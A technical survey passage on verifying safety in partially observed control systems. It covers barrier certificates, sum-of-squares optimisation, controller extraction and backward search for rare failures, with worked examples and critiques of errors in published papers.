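*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar conditions for robots with neural-network policies. When a new obstacle appears after deployment, its method keeps the old certificate outside a box around the obstacle and constructs a new one inside it. The method compares the two certificates wherever the robot can enter or leave the box. On entry, the highest value of the new certificate must not exceed a fixed multiple of the lowest value of the old one, and on exit the roles reverse. Comparing these extremes is stricter than comparing each point with its successor, but it needs only two bounds for each crossing. In tests on four control tasks with five new obstacles, the method restored a proof of safety every time, within tens of seconds on average. Retraining the policy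 and certificate from scratch failed in most cases.

Control theorists recognised the need for such conditions long before the POMDP theorem. *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) uses a separate function for each mode of a system and requires conditions on every switch between modes. *Automatic Synthesis of Piecewise Linear Quadratic Invariants for Programs* (2014) describes stability proofs for systems whose update rule depends on the current region. It identifies the main difficulty as ensuring a decrease whenever the system changes region.

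### Searching for a certificate on distributions

The corner test checks a given polytope. Akshay and colleagues developed a method that searches for one automatically. Their method is for robot swarms whose distribution over positions evolves the way a belief does when there are no observations.

Their requirement has two parts. The distribution of robots must eventually enter a target set T, and it must stay in a safe set H until then. A certificate consists of a set I of distributions and a function R that satisfy five conditions:

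- I contains the initial distribution.
- One step from any distribution in I that is outside T leads to another distribution in I.
- I lies inside H.
- R is never negative on I.
- R falls by at least 1 at every step from a distribution in I that is outside T.

The first three conditions make I an invariant set until the swarm reaches the target. The last two ensure that the swarm gets there, because R cannot keep falling by 1 without becoming negative. If R starts at 50, the swarm reaches the target within 50 steps. I is enough if only safety needs to be proved.

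Suppose the self-restarting machine has no alarm and the operator always runs it, so the fault probability p becomes 0.1 + 0.4p at each step. The machine starts out faulty (p = 1), and the target is p ≤ 0.2. We can prove that p reaches the target by using the function R = 50p, which falls by 50(0.6p − 0.1) at each step. This decrease is at least 1 whenever p is at least 0.2, so p reaches the target within 50 steps. It actually takes four steps, with p falling to 0.5, 0.3, 0.22 and then 0.188.

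Whenever the swarm meets the requirement and the target itself is safe, a certificate exists: let I contain the distributions up to the first one in the target, and let R count the remaining steps. But constructing this certificate requires already knowing that the swarm meets the requirement, so Akshay and colleagues search only for affine certificates, in which R is a linear function plus a constant and linear inequalities define I. The user chooses the number of inequalities, and the program treats their coefficients as unknowns.

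The conditions must hold for infinitely many distributions, which a solver cannot check one at a time. A version of Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities from 1902, removes this difficulty. It implies that if some linear inequalities have a common solution, another inequality follows from them exactly when it is a combination of them with non-negative multipliers, plus a non-negative constant. For example, let I be the set p ≤ c for the self-restarting machine without an alarm. The next belief satisfies the same limit if c − 0.1 − 0.4p ≥ 0 whenever c − p ≥ 0. The identity

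c − 0.1 − 0.4p = 0.4(c − p) + (0.6c − 0.1)

proves this as long as c is at least 1/6. If the machine starts with p at most 1/6, its fault probability therefore never exceeds 1/6. In the general search, both the multiplier (here 0.4) and the limit c are unknown, so their product makes the problem quadratic. The program passes the resulting equations and inequalities to an SMT solver, which searches for numbers that satisfy them all.

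Any certificate that the program returns is a valid proof. If an affine certificate exists, the program will find it for some number of inequalities, given enough time. The program can also choose the policy, which adds unknowns. Akshay and colleagues tested verification and policy search on five grid worlds, and verification alone on two Markov chains that model insulin in the body and web page ranking. The program verified all seven given systems but found policies for only three of the five grids within ten minutes. One inequality for I was enough in every case. The largest grid had 88 reachable states and 280 actions. To verify its given policy, the program took 68 seconds to set up the constraints and 2 seconds to solve them, but it did not find a policy for that grid within the time limit.

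The same search can handle beliefs with informative observations. The inequality c · M(a, z)b ≥ 0 from the corner test is linear in b, so Farkas' lemma applies separately to each region and observation. The unknown coefficients again appear in quadratic constraints, whose number grows with the number of regions, observations and faces. Akshay and colleagues also extend their method to policies whose action probabilities depend on the current distribution, much as a POMDP policy depends on the belief. When the program also has to find such a policy, it may fail to find one even if one with an affine certificate exists.

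### Checking learned controllers

Two methods from 2026 take policies that are hard to verify directly and replace them with finite-state controllers. They then use Storm to compute probabilities on the chain of state-memory pairs. Their guarantees concern the probability of staying safe or reaching a target, not the belief threshold.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if some policy stays safe forever with probability above a limit α, then some finite-state controller does too. Their program, CPLUS, learns such a controller by querying the planner DESPOT for its action after various histories. DESPOT chooses actions by sampling possible futures and does not guarantee safety. CPLUS builds the smallest controller consistent with the planner's actions so far, and Storm computes the controller's probability of staying safe. If this probability is too low, Storm returns a set of unsafe paths.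 CPLUS searches these paths for a point where the controller and the planner choose different actions, and uses it to refine the controller.

In the example of the robot on the coloured grid, the first controller always moves right. It leaves the grid within four steps with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, but the probability of failure must be below 0.3. After one refinement, the controller has four memory states, enough to follow the plan that stays safe with probability 0.729, so it passes. Any controller that passes meets the safety requirement, even if the planner's advice is poor, because Storm checks the controller itself.

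The number of memory states can grow quickly. In a game where players must identify which card someone has added to a deck, CPLUS needed 356 memory states and 225 seconds for one version, and it failed on the next larger one. Another tool, PAYNT, which searches through controllers of increasing size, failed on both. But on random grids with holes to avoid, PAYNT usually found a controller with one memory state in about a hundredth of a second or less. When the required probability of safety was 0.5, CPLUS solved all five 5 × 5 grids but none of the 20 × 20 grids, while PAYNT solved four of the 20 × 20 grids. Storm can also search for a policy by exploring beliefs, but on these grids it examined millions of beliefs without finding a policy with a guaranteed nonzero probability of staying safe.

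Hudák and colleagues start from recurrent neural networks and estimate each network's performance from 512 simulations. Such estimates are weak evidence about rare failures, since even a policy that fails once in 200 runs has about an 8% chance of showing no failure in 512. To extract a controller, they train a second network with a small, fixed number of memory states to imitate the first. Their experiments include these probabilities of reaching a target:

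| Model | States | Neural network (simulated) | Extracted controller (exact) | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The extracted controllers needed only three memory states on average. Training took about 23 minutes and extraction another 2 to 8. SAYNT, an existing planner that combines belief exploration with a search over controllers, had half an hour for each model and did better on one smaller problem, in which a rover collects rocks.

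The exact figures apply only to the extracted controllers. In the drone model, the controller's probability of success is 0.03 lower than the network's estimated probability, so the two do not behave identically. A designer who wants the guarantee must deploy the controller instead of the network. A belief-threshold requirement also needs a separate check, such as the one with a polytope for each memory state. For a model with hundreds of thousands of hidden states, each polytope would have about as many dimensions, so this check would be much harder than computing the probabilities in the table.

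## Computing a certificate with polynomial optimisation

A computer can search for a barrier certificate B if we restrict B to polynomials in the belief. Every condition on B then requires some polynomial to be non-negative on some set, and sum-of-squares programming is a standard way to prove this.

### Sums of squares

A polynomial is a sum of squares if it equals q₁² + … + q_k² for some polynomials q₁, …, q_k. Such a polynomial is never negative. For example, x² − 4x + 5 equals (x − 2)² + 1.

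To find the squares automatically, we list the monomials up to half the polynomial's degree in a vector z, here (1, x), and look for a symmetric matrix Q with

x² − 4x + 5 = zᵀQz.

The matrix with rows (5, −2) and (−2, 1) works. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such Q is positive semidefinite, meaning vᵀQv is at least 0 for every vector v. Matching coefficients gives linear equations in the entries of Q, so finding Q is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that solvers handle in polynomial time to any chosen accuracy. The polynomial's own coefficients may also be unknown, as long as they enter linearly, so we can search for B.

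Some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares, so failing to find a sum-of-squares decomposition doesn't show that a polynomial is negative anywhere. The best-known example is Motzkin's polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* (Ahmadi and Majumdar, 2017) shows that multiplying it by (x² + y² + 1)² gives a sum of squares, which proves that it is never negative. (This is Amir Ali Ahmadi, not the Mohamadreza Ahmadi who led the POMDP papers.)

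### Multipliers and their signs

The conditions on B have to hold only for certain beliefs. Suppose we want p ≥ 0 wherever g ≥ 0. It is enough to find sums of squares σ₀ and σ₁ with

p = σ₀ + σ₁g,

because both terms are non-negative wherever g is. The polynomial σ₁ is called a multiplier. The rule for signs follows from this identity: write each constraint in the form g ≥ 0, subtract σ₁g from p, and require the remainder to be a sum of squares. Several constraints get one multiplier each. For an equation h = 0, the multiplier can be any polynomial, since the term vanishes.

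For beliefs, the constraints always include the simplex, where b(s) ≥ 0 for every state s and the entries sum to 1. By a theorem of Mihai Putinar, every polynomial that is strictly positive on the simplex has a representation of this kind, although its multipliers may need a high degree. Proving non-negativity is NP-hard even for quadratic polynomials on a polytope (Majumdar, Hall and Ahmadi, 2019, *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming*).

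### A search, step by step

The original machine starts from p = 0.05, with any action allowed. We want to prove that p is at most 0.5 after one step.

We try degree one in p, with separate coefficients for each time. In a real search the solver finds the coefficients. Here B(0, p) = 2p − 0.18 and B(1, p) = p − 0.5 work.

After a run and a quiet reading, the new belief is M/N, where M = 0.1 + 0.9p and N = 3.7 − 2.7p. Substituting this into the certificate condition gives the requirement B(1, M/N) ≤ B(0, p).

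**Clear the denominator.** If B has degree d, we multiply both sides by N^d. Since N is proportional to the probability of the observation, it is never negative on the simplex, and the inequality keeps its direction. If N is zero, the observation is impossible and both sides vanish. In the example, the condition becomes

−5.4p² + 5.636p + 1.084 ≥ 0.

**Adding the multipliers.** This polynomial is negative for large p, so it isn't a sum of squares. But it equals 5.4p(1 − p) + 0.236p + 1.084, where every term is non-negative when p is between 0 and 1. The p(1 − p) term is allowed because products of constraints are also valid terms. For a run and an alarm, the polynomial is 5.4p² − 0.136p + 0.016, or about 5.4(p − 0.0126)² + 0.0151, which needs no multipliers. The two conditions for repair are similar. On the forbidden beliefs, B(1, p) is 1 × (p − 0.5), so the multiplier is 1. With a fixed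 policy, we would also subtract a multiplier times each inequality that defines the policy region.

The solver returns decimal approximations, which still need an exact check that we can do by hand here. At the initial belief, B(0, 0.05) = −0.08, so the certificate is valid.

### Two errors in the published programs

On the forbidden beliefs, b(U) − λ is positive, so the correct condition is that

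B(τ, b) − σ(b)(b(U) − λ) − s

is a sum of squares, where σ is a multiplier and s is a small positive number. In *Privacy Verification in POMDPs via Barrier Certificates*, Ahmadi and colleagues subtract the term correctly. In *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, Ahmadi and colleagues add it instead, as do Ahmadi and colleagues in *Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates*. With a plus sign, the condition makes B positive where b(U) ≤ λ, so it separates the initial belief from the acceptable beliefs and leaves the forbidden ones unchecked.

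An unsafe system can pass this check. Suppose the state never changes and observations carry no information, so the belief in the unsafe state stays at p = 0.9, and let the threshold be λ = 0.5. The function B(t, p) = 0.7 − p is −0.2 at the start and never rises. Adding p − 0.5 to B and subtracting s = 0.1 leaves 0.1, which is a square. The published program therefore accepts B as a certificate, although the belief is above the threshold at every time.

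The plus sign is right when the forbidden beliefs lie below the threshold. They do in *Barrier Certificates for Assured Machine Teaching* (Ahmadi, Wu and colleagues, 2018), where a teacher fails if the belief in the correct answer is too low. This may explain the slip. In the paper on uncertain POMDPs, the term that restricts each transition probability to its interval also has the wrong sign, so the program there checks values outside the interval.

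The second error is that the published condition for B not to rise omits the terms that restrict it to the simplex, so it must hold for all real vectors, including ones with negative entries. This is sound but far too strict. For the machine, suppose B(t, p) = α_t p + β_t. After clearing the denominator, the coefficient of p² is 2.7α₀ for a run with an alarm and −2.7α₀ for a run with a quiet reading. Both polynomials must be nonnegative for large p, so α₀ = 0. The remaining terms then force α₁ = 0 and β₁ = β₀, so B is constant and useless. With the simplex terms included, the degree-one certificate above satisfies the condition.

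### Never rising or never crossing zero

For safety over unlimited time, the choice of condition matters more than the degree. Consider the policy "run if p is at most 0.2, otherwise repair" with λ = 0.61. The function B = p − 0.61, which matches the interval that passed the corner test, proves it safe if B only has to stay non-positive. The tightest case is a run followed by an alarm, where clearing the denominator gives

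0.393 − 1.953p = 1.953(0.2 − p) + 0.0024.

The right side is positive throughout the run region, and 1.953 is the multiplier for that region. After a repair and an alarm, the corresponding expression is 0.61 − 0.217p, which is positive for every belief.

If B must never rise, no polynomial of any degree works, for the same reason as with the self-restarting machine. One repair with a quiet reading takes any belief above 0.2 into the run region, and quiet runs there bring the belief towards 1/27, or about 0.037. B must therefore be lowest at 1/27.

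From 1/27, a run with an alarm takes the belief to 8/21 (about 0.381), and a repair with a quiet reading takes it to 1/102. Quiet runs then bring it back through 0.0296, 0.0350, 0.0365 and infinitely many other values. B is at its minimum at 1/27 and cannot rise along this path, so it has the same value at all these points. It must therefore be constant, which makes it useless as a certificate.

The obstacle is specific to polynomials. The function max(p, 14/23) − 0.61 never rises under this policy and proves the same threshold, but it has a corner at 14/23. It is usually easier to search for polynomials that keep their sign than for functions with corners. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) also defines a discrete-time certificate by its sign alone.

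To preserve the sign, it is enough that

σB(b) − N^d B(M/N) ≥ 0

for every belief, with σ non-negative. If B(b) is at most 0, then so is B at the next belief. The drawback is that σ and B are both unknown and multiplied together, so the problem is no longer a semidefinite program. One remedy is to fix σ, solve for B, then fix B and solve for σ, and repeat, although this may miss a solution. Another is to try several constants for σ. For the self-restarting machine with any action allowed and B = p − 0.72, the constant 0.74 works for a run with an alarm, because

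0.74(p − 0.72) − (0.736p − 0.536) = 0.004p + 0.0032.

The other pairs of action and observation work with constants of their own.

### Checking the solver's answer exactly

Semidefinite solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so the identity they return holds only approximately. *Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2023) gives a typical solver accuracy of about 10⁻⁸ but notes that this does not guarantee the accuracy of a sum-of-squares solution. Small errors can invalidate a certificate when the margin is small. For the policy above, the smallest c for which p − c is a valid certificate is 14/23, or about 0.6087. The certificate remains valid if c is rounded up to 0.609 but not if it is rounded down to 0.608.

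One way to obtain a proof is to convert every coefficient to a fraction and compute the difference between the two sides of the identity exactly, as *Formal Proofs for Nonlinear Optimization* (2014) does. Every monomial lies between 0 and 1 on the simplex, so the difference there is at most the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The certificate is valid if its slack exceeds this sum and exact arithmetic confirms that each rounded matrix is positive semidefinite.

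Alternatively, one can adjust the rounded matrix so that the identity holds exactly, then check that it is still positive semidefinite. This can fail when the original problem has no slack. *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (2026) describes methods that reserve slack before solving, to absorb the rounding error. *Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019) lists two other options: checking the finished certificate with a symbolic solver, and solving the whole program in exact arithmetic, which is practical only for small problems.

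The inventory example in the privacy paper by Ahmadi and colleagues shows why such checks are necessary. A company's stock is normal, low or high, and the last two levels are secret. A competitor sees which of two purchases the company makes and whether the interval between purchases is short or long. The paper reports the lowest threshold that it could certify for all time at each degree:

| Degree of B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
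|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified threshold | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Time in seconds | 5.38 | 8.37 | 12.03 | 18.42 | 27.09 |

All five thresholds are wrong for the model as printed. With the second purchase and a long interval, the competitor's belief in a secret level rises from its initial value to 0.916. A second such step raises it to 0.939, which is above even the 0.93 certified at degree 2. Repeating the step brings the belief to about 0.934 from any starting point, so a different initial belief would not make the thresholds correct.

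The printed degree-2 certificate also fails the required conditions. It should be negative at the initial belief, but its minimum over the whole simplex is about 3.28.

In a version without observations, the paper certifies a threshold of 0.42, yet after any purchase the probability of a secret level is at least 0.65. The likely cause of this discrepancy is the printed initial distribution, (0.1, 0.2, 0.2), which sums to 0.5 instead of 1. Without observations, the update never rescales the vector, so every later "belief" also sums to 0.5.

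### How large the programs get

For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, the vector z has one entry for each of the C(n + d, d) monomials of degree at most d, and the matrix Q has the same number of rows. If B has degree d and must never rise, clearing the denominator produces a term N^d B(b) of degree 2d, so this condition requires a Q of that size.

For a quadratic B, Q has 153 rows and 11,781 distinct entries with 16 states, and 5,151 rows and about 13 million distinct entries with 100 states. The program needs one such matrix for every pair of action and observation, and a separate set of them for every time step if B depends on time. Beliefs sum to 1, so we can remove one variable, but this barely changes the totals.

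A constant σ can make the sign condition much smaller, because σB(b) − N^d B(M/N) then has degree d instead of 2d. For a quadratic B, the matrix has 17 rows for 16 states and 101 rows for 100 states, plus the multipliers for the simplex.

In 2017, Ahmadi and Majumdar put the practical limit for polynomials of degree 4 or 6 without special structure at about a dozen variables. They proposed an alternative that needs less computation. It allows only sums, with non-negative weights, of squares of single monomials and squares of sums or differences of two monomials. A polynomial of this form is called diagonally dominant, because it has a matrix Q in which each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. These constraints are linear once we introduce extra variables for the absolute values, so we can solve a linear program instead of a semidefinite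 one.

However, the search misses some sums of squares. For x² − 4x + 5, the second row of Q is (−2, 1), and the linear program excludes the polynomial because the diagonal entry, 1, is less than |−2|. A middle option lets each pair of monomials have its own coefficients, as in (x − 2)². This gives a second-order cone program, which is harder to solve than a linear program but easier than a semidefinite one.

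Beliefs also allow a test without squares. According to a theorem by George Pólya, if all terms of a polynomial have the same degree and it is positive on the simplex, then multiplying it by a high enough power of the sum of the variables makes all its coefficients positive. Any polynomial in the belief can be given terms of equal degree by multiplying the lower ones by the sum of the entries, which is 1. For the quiet run in the worked example, with x = 1 − p and y = p, this gives

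1.084x² + 7.804xy + 1.32y².

All three coefficients are already positive, so the inequality holds on the simplex.

Majumdar and colleagues describe other ways to reduce the computation, such as exploiting symmetry or splitting a matrix with many zeros into smaller ones. For sparse linear systems, splitting made the search for a stability proof up to about 80 times faster. Splitting may help less with beliefs, because the divisor N sums contributions from every state that can produce the observation. Multiplying by N^d therefore mixes variables that would otherwise stay separate.

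### Advertisement scheduling

Ahmadi and colleagues test their method for enclosing the reachable beliefs on a model of a live-streaming site. A viewer's interest is low, medium or high. The only observation is the number of likes the viewer gives in an interval, recorded as few (up to 3), some (4 to 6) or many. This number follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2, 4 or 6, depending on the interest level. The policy shows advertisements only when the belief in high interest is below 0.5.

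The study tests whether the site's belief, which starts at 1/3 for each level of interest, can ever reach certainty that interest is high. The region computed with polynomials of degree one includes this certainty, but the region computed with degree three excludes it. Simulated beliefs also stay away from it.

The one-step bound gives a stronger answer by hand. The most favourable case is a viewer who is certainly highly interested, sees no advertisement and then gives many likes. The new belief in high interest is

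0.7 × 0.3937 / (0.7 × 0.3937 + 0.2 × 0.1106 + 0.1 × 0.0046),

or about 0.924. No later belief can exceed this value under any policy. If every interval brings many likes, the belief under the given policy settles at about 0.90.

The degree-three region cannot be an exact solution of the program as printed, which requires that V never increase inside the region. As in the machine example, V must then have the same value at every belief reachable from the one to which repeating a single action and observation converges. In this model, no polynomial curve contains all of these beliefs, so V must be constant, whatever its degree. The polynomial therefore does not prove the paper's conclusion, although the conclusion is true by the one-step bound.

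### Machine teaching

In the second study by Ahmadi and colleagues, a teacher guides a learner to a target cell on a 4 by 4 grid. The learner's current cell is the hidden state, and the teacher's action is to show one of the 16 cells as an example. The learner prefers to move to nearby cells that the examples have not ruled out, and its answers are either right or wrong.

The study compares two teaching algorithms. Myopic picks the example that gives the target the best worst-case position among the learner's remaining options. Ada-L steers the learner through intermediate cells closer to the target. The learner starts in cell (1, 1). For each algorithm, Ahmadi and colleagues start with 16 trials and reduce the number until they can no longer find a certificate that the belief in the target reaches λ. They use degree-2 polynomials and the diagonally dominant relaxation.

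| Target | λ | Myopic: trials | Ada-L: trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0.6 | 9 | not reported |
| (3, 3) | 0.8 | 11 | 6 |
| (3, 3) | 0.9 | not reported | 7 |
| (3, 4) | 0.55 | 15 | not reported |
| (3, 4) | 0.8 | no certificate found | 9 |
| (3, 4) | 0.9 | not reported | 10 |

The plus sign in the program is correct here, because a belief in the target below λ counts as failure. But the results depend on the region-wise theorem, which doesn't link the certificates of neighbouring regions, so none of these trial counts is proved. Even with a sound theorem, failing to find a certificate for Myopic would not show that it teaches badly. The simulated teaching sequences, in which Ada-L does better, are better evidence of that.

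The study's description of the observations also seems inconsistent with its results. If the teacher observed the learner's cell at each step, as the study describes, the belief in the target would always be 0 or 1 after an observation, and thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 would be the same requirement. But the trial counts for Ada-L differ between the two thresholds, which suggests that the program used only the right-or-wrong answers, or that its certificates were too weak to find the true minimum.

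### Newer solvers and learned certificates

Much of the recent progress comes from shrinking the vector z. In *Neural Sum-of-Squares*, Pelleriti, Spiegel and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict which monomials a polynomial needs. For example, 4x⁴ + 12x²y² + 9y⁴ + 1 needs only 1, x² and y² of the six monomials in the full list. If the prediction leaves out a necessary monomial, the program adds candidates and tries again, using the full list if it has to. A bad prediction therefore slows the program but does not make it miss a sum of squares.

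Pelleriti and colleagues trained the network on more than 100 million polynomials, tested it on problems with up to 100 variables, and report speedups of over 100 times. But they built the training polynomials from short lists of monomials, and the conditions for a belief certificate may need long lists because the divisor mixes the variables. The gain for POMDPs could therefore be smaller. The method also takes a polynomial with known coefficients as input, so it is better suited to checking a proposed B than to searching for one.

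Sum-of-squares programs can also bound probabilities instead of covering every observation sequence. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) derives conditions for such bounds from dynamic programming, which computes the probability of staying safe by working backwards from the end of the mission. Its certificates give lower bounds on that probability, and a similar construction gives upper bounds. For a POMDP, this approach is better suited to a limit on the probability of ever being unsafe than to the belief threshold.

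A neural network can serve as the certificate, which removes the restriction to polynomials and allows shapes close to max(p, 14/23) − 0.61. *Learning Barrier Certificates* certifies the closed system formed by a policy and a learned model of its environment. It notes that finding a certificate requires a model of the dynamics, which in practice is often only approximate. If a POMDP's tables are known, the belief update is exact and this problem does not arise. But training tests the network only at sampled beliefs, and a proof must also cover all the beliefs in between.

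## Looking for unsafe beliefs when no proof is found

Failing to find a certificate does not settle whether the POMDP is safe. The next step is to look for a counterexample, which is a sequence of actions and observations that leads from the initial belief to a forbidden one. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) calls this task falsification, as opposed to verification.

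The machine with the policy "run if p is at most 0.2, otherwise repair" is safe at λ = 0.61 but not at λ = 0.6. Twelve alarms in a row take the belief from 0.05 to 0.6002. A shorter violation takes nine steps, and the alarm sounds every time except the second. The belief goes through 0.404, 0.010, 0.329, 0.120, 0.512, 0.178, 0.584 and 0.199 to 0.607.

### Why forward simulation misses rare failures

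The simplest search runs the policy from the initial belief many times and draws each observation with its true probability. The nine observation probabilities along the short violation multiply to about 0.00003, or 1 in 33,000, and no other sequence of nine steps or fewer breaks the threshold. Ten thousand simulated nine-step missions would therefore have only a 26% chance of finding the violation. A 95% chance requires about 100,000 missions.

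Estimating how often a failure happens takes more runs than finding one. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) gives the relative variance of the estimate as (1 − ρ)/(ρN), where ρ is the failure probability and N is the number of simulated missions. A typical relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100/ρ missions, which is 3.3 million for the machine. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), roughly 800 million simulations of a car at an intersection took three weeks and produced 5,020 failures, about one in 159,000.

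Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects the estimated probability to account for this. For the machine, we could toss a fair coin to choose each observation. One mission in 512 would then follow the violating sequence, and giving each such mission a weight of 0.0153 instead of 1 recovers the true probability. Tossing a coin is a crude method, and for larger systems researchers train a program to choose the disturbances. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two methods of this kind to a commercial self-driving truck system and found failures where plain simulation had found none.

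### Working backwards on the machine

Another approach starts from the forbidden beliefs and asks what could have come before them. Under the policy, only a run with an alarm can take the belief above 0.6, and only from a belief above 0.192. Since the policy runs the machine only up to 0.2, the previous belief must lie between 0.192 and 0.2. Only a repair with an alarm leads there, from a belief between 0.560 and 0.588. Repeating this gives the following ranges:

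| Steps before the violation | Belief in a fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.192 to 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.560 to 0.588 |
| 3 | 0.157 to 0.181 |
| 4 | 0.446 to 0.525 |
| 5 | 0.075 to 0.129 |
| 6 | 0.162 to 0.357 |
| 7 | 0 to 0.024, or 0.461 to 1 |
| 8 | 0.084 to 0.912 |

Nine steps before the violation, the set includes every belief from 0 to 0.2. This includes the initial belief of 0.05, which is in none of the ranges for fewer steps, so the violation takes at least nine steps to reach.

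A complete backward search can also prove safety. At λ = 0.61, running the machine leads into the forbidden region only from beliefs above 0.201, where the policy repairs the machine instead. No belief outside the forbidden region therefore leads into it, so the search ends after one step and the policy is safe for all time. But with more states, each range becomes a collection of polytopes, which can grow at every step because each policy region and observation adds its own polytopes.

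### Backward Monte Carlo Tree Search

Yildiz, Yel and colleagues (2026), in *Backward Monte Carlo Tree Search*, sample the backward search instead of carrying it out in full. Their method takes an alpha-vector policy and a failure state, such as a collision. It assumes that the agent recognises the failure when it happens, so the search starts from the belief that puts probability 1 on that state. It then builds a tree of earlier beliefs, one time step per layer, by repeating four steps:

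1. Draw the observation z that led to the current belief b′, with probability proportional to how likely the states in b′ are to produce it.
2. Choose the action a that came before it. The rule favours actions that have led to probable paths so far, with a bonus for actions that it has rarely tried.
3. Solve a linear program for the beliefs at which the policy takes a and from which z leads to b′.
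4. Draw one belief from the solutions and continue from there.

The difficulty in the third step is that the belief update divides by the probability of the observation. Yildiz and colleagues avoid this by solving for an unscaled vector x instead of the earlier belief itself. The program minimises the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of b′ and M(a, z)x, subject to these conditions:

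- No entry of x is negative.
- The entries of M(a, z)x sum to 1.
- (α − αₖ) · x ≥ 0 for every other vector αₖ, where α is the vector attached to a.
- The observation has at least a chosen probability κ.

The earlier belief is x divided by the sum of its entries. For the last step of the machine's violation, b′ is (0.393, 0.607) and the solution is x = (2.18, 0.54). The entries sum to 2.72, so the earlier belief in a fault is 0.54/2.72, or 0.199. The probability of the alarm is 1/2.72, or 0.367.

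The condition on κ keeps the tree away from beliefs that could lead to b′ only through a very unlikely observation. A preliminary linear program finds the largest feasible κ, and the method draws a value between 0 and that maximum, with higher values more likely. There are often many solutions, which form a polytope. The method lists the polytope's corners and draws a random mixture of them, giving more weight to corners where the observation is more likely.

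If the minimum difference is zero, the earlier belief leads exactly to b′. Otherwise it leads only to a nearby belief, and Yildiz and colleagues assume that the gap is negligible. That assumption can be wrong for the machine when the agent does not recognise the failure. If the search starts from certainty of a fault, the closest predecessor under a run is p = 0.2, which leads only to 0.609.

### From branches to a risk estimate

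Each branch of the tree is weighted by the probability of its observation, given the earlier belief and the action. To estimate the risk at a belief in the tree, the method replays the recorded actions and observations forwards and multiplies these probabilities. For the machine's nine-step violation, the product would be 0.00003, as given earlier.

This product should be a lower bound on the probability of failure, because other observation sequences may also end in failure. The paper's proof compares sets of starting beliefs instead of sequences from the same belief, but the bound still follows if the policy takes the recorded actions and the sequence ends in failure. When the backward steps are inexact, neither condition is guaranteed. The forward replay may drift into a policy region where the agent would take a different action, but the calculation still uses the recorded one.

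To make an estimate for a belief that is not in the tree, the method finds the nearest belief that is, measured by ordinary distance, and assumes that the agent would follow the same sequence of actions. Yildiz and colleagues suggest using this estimate to warn a driver in real time. However, the estimate is not a guaranteed lower bound, because two very close beliefs can lead to different actions. Under the machine's policy, for example, the agent runs the machine at a belief of 0.199 but repairs it at 0.201. An alarm then raises the first belief to 0.608 and lowers the second to 0.076.

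### The gridworld and driving experiments

The gridworld has 64 cells. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7, and the sensor reports the correct cell with probability 0.9. To test their estimates, Yildiz and colleagues first built a tree of 896 beliefs that lead to a desired goal cell within ten steps, then compared the tree's estimates with 100,000 forward simulations from each belief. The estimates are meant to be lower bounds, and they were below the simulated probabilities. When the simulations had to follow the recorded actions and observations, the median difference was less than 1.5 percentage points at every depth. Far from the goal, a small difference is weaker evidence of accuracy because the probabilities themselves are close to zero.

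Yildiz and colleagues then built a tree of 3,187 beliefs that lead to an unsafe cell. The paper gives this cell as (2, 3) in one place and (2, 5) in others. In the driving experiment, a car turning left across an intersection must infer another car's intended route from noisy observations. They estimated the POMDP's tables from 100,000 simulated scenarios and built a tree of 5,261 beliefs that covers the two seconds before a collision in steps of 0.1 seconds.

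In both cases they retrained the policy by adding the unsafe beliefs to the list at which a standard planning algorithm computes alpha vectors. These are the estimated probabilities of failure before and after retraining:

| Time before failure | Median before | Median after | Maximum before | Maximum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 1 step | 20.81% | 0.12% | 29.09% | 27.61% |
| Grid, 2 steps | 5.62% | 0.09% | 13.20% | 4.94% |
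| Grid, 5 steps | 0.87% | 0.00% | 13.31% | 0.00% |
| Car, 0.1 seconds | 60.26% | 35.03% | 77.01% | 52.33% |
| Car, 0.5 seconds | 20.39% | 1.41% | 21.28% | 3.07% |
| Car, 2 seconds | 5.03% | 0.000008% | 5.49% | 0.00008% |

Retraining helped most when the agent still had time to react. When the agent was one step from the unsafe cell, the worst belief was almost as dangerous as before retraining. At least one of the driving figures must be wrong, because the initial policy's median at 0.7 seconds is 16.73%, which is higher than its maximum of 15.91%.

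Each layer has the same number of beliefs before and after retraining, which suggests that Yildiz and colleagues re-evaluated the old beliefs and did not search again under the new policy. They also tested random beliefs near those in the tree, where the mean improvement was 8.04%. But the new policy may have unsafe beliefs of its own elsewhere.

The paper compares speed only through a line on a graph, which shows how many forward simulations take as long as one backward search, and gives no running times in seconds. It also doesn't compare the backward search with importance sampling, a more natural competitor than plain simulation, which is known to be weak at finding rare failures.

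The true risk can increase even when the lower bound falls, although Yildiz and colleagues write that lowering the bound guarantees that it does not. Suppose that two observation sequences lead to a crash, each with probability 0.1, and the tree contains only one of them. If retraining removes that one but raises the probability of the other to 0.3, the bound falls from 0.1 to 0 while the true risk rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

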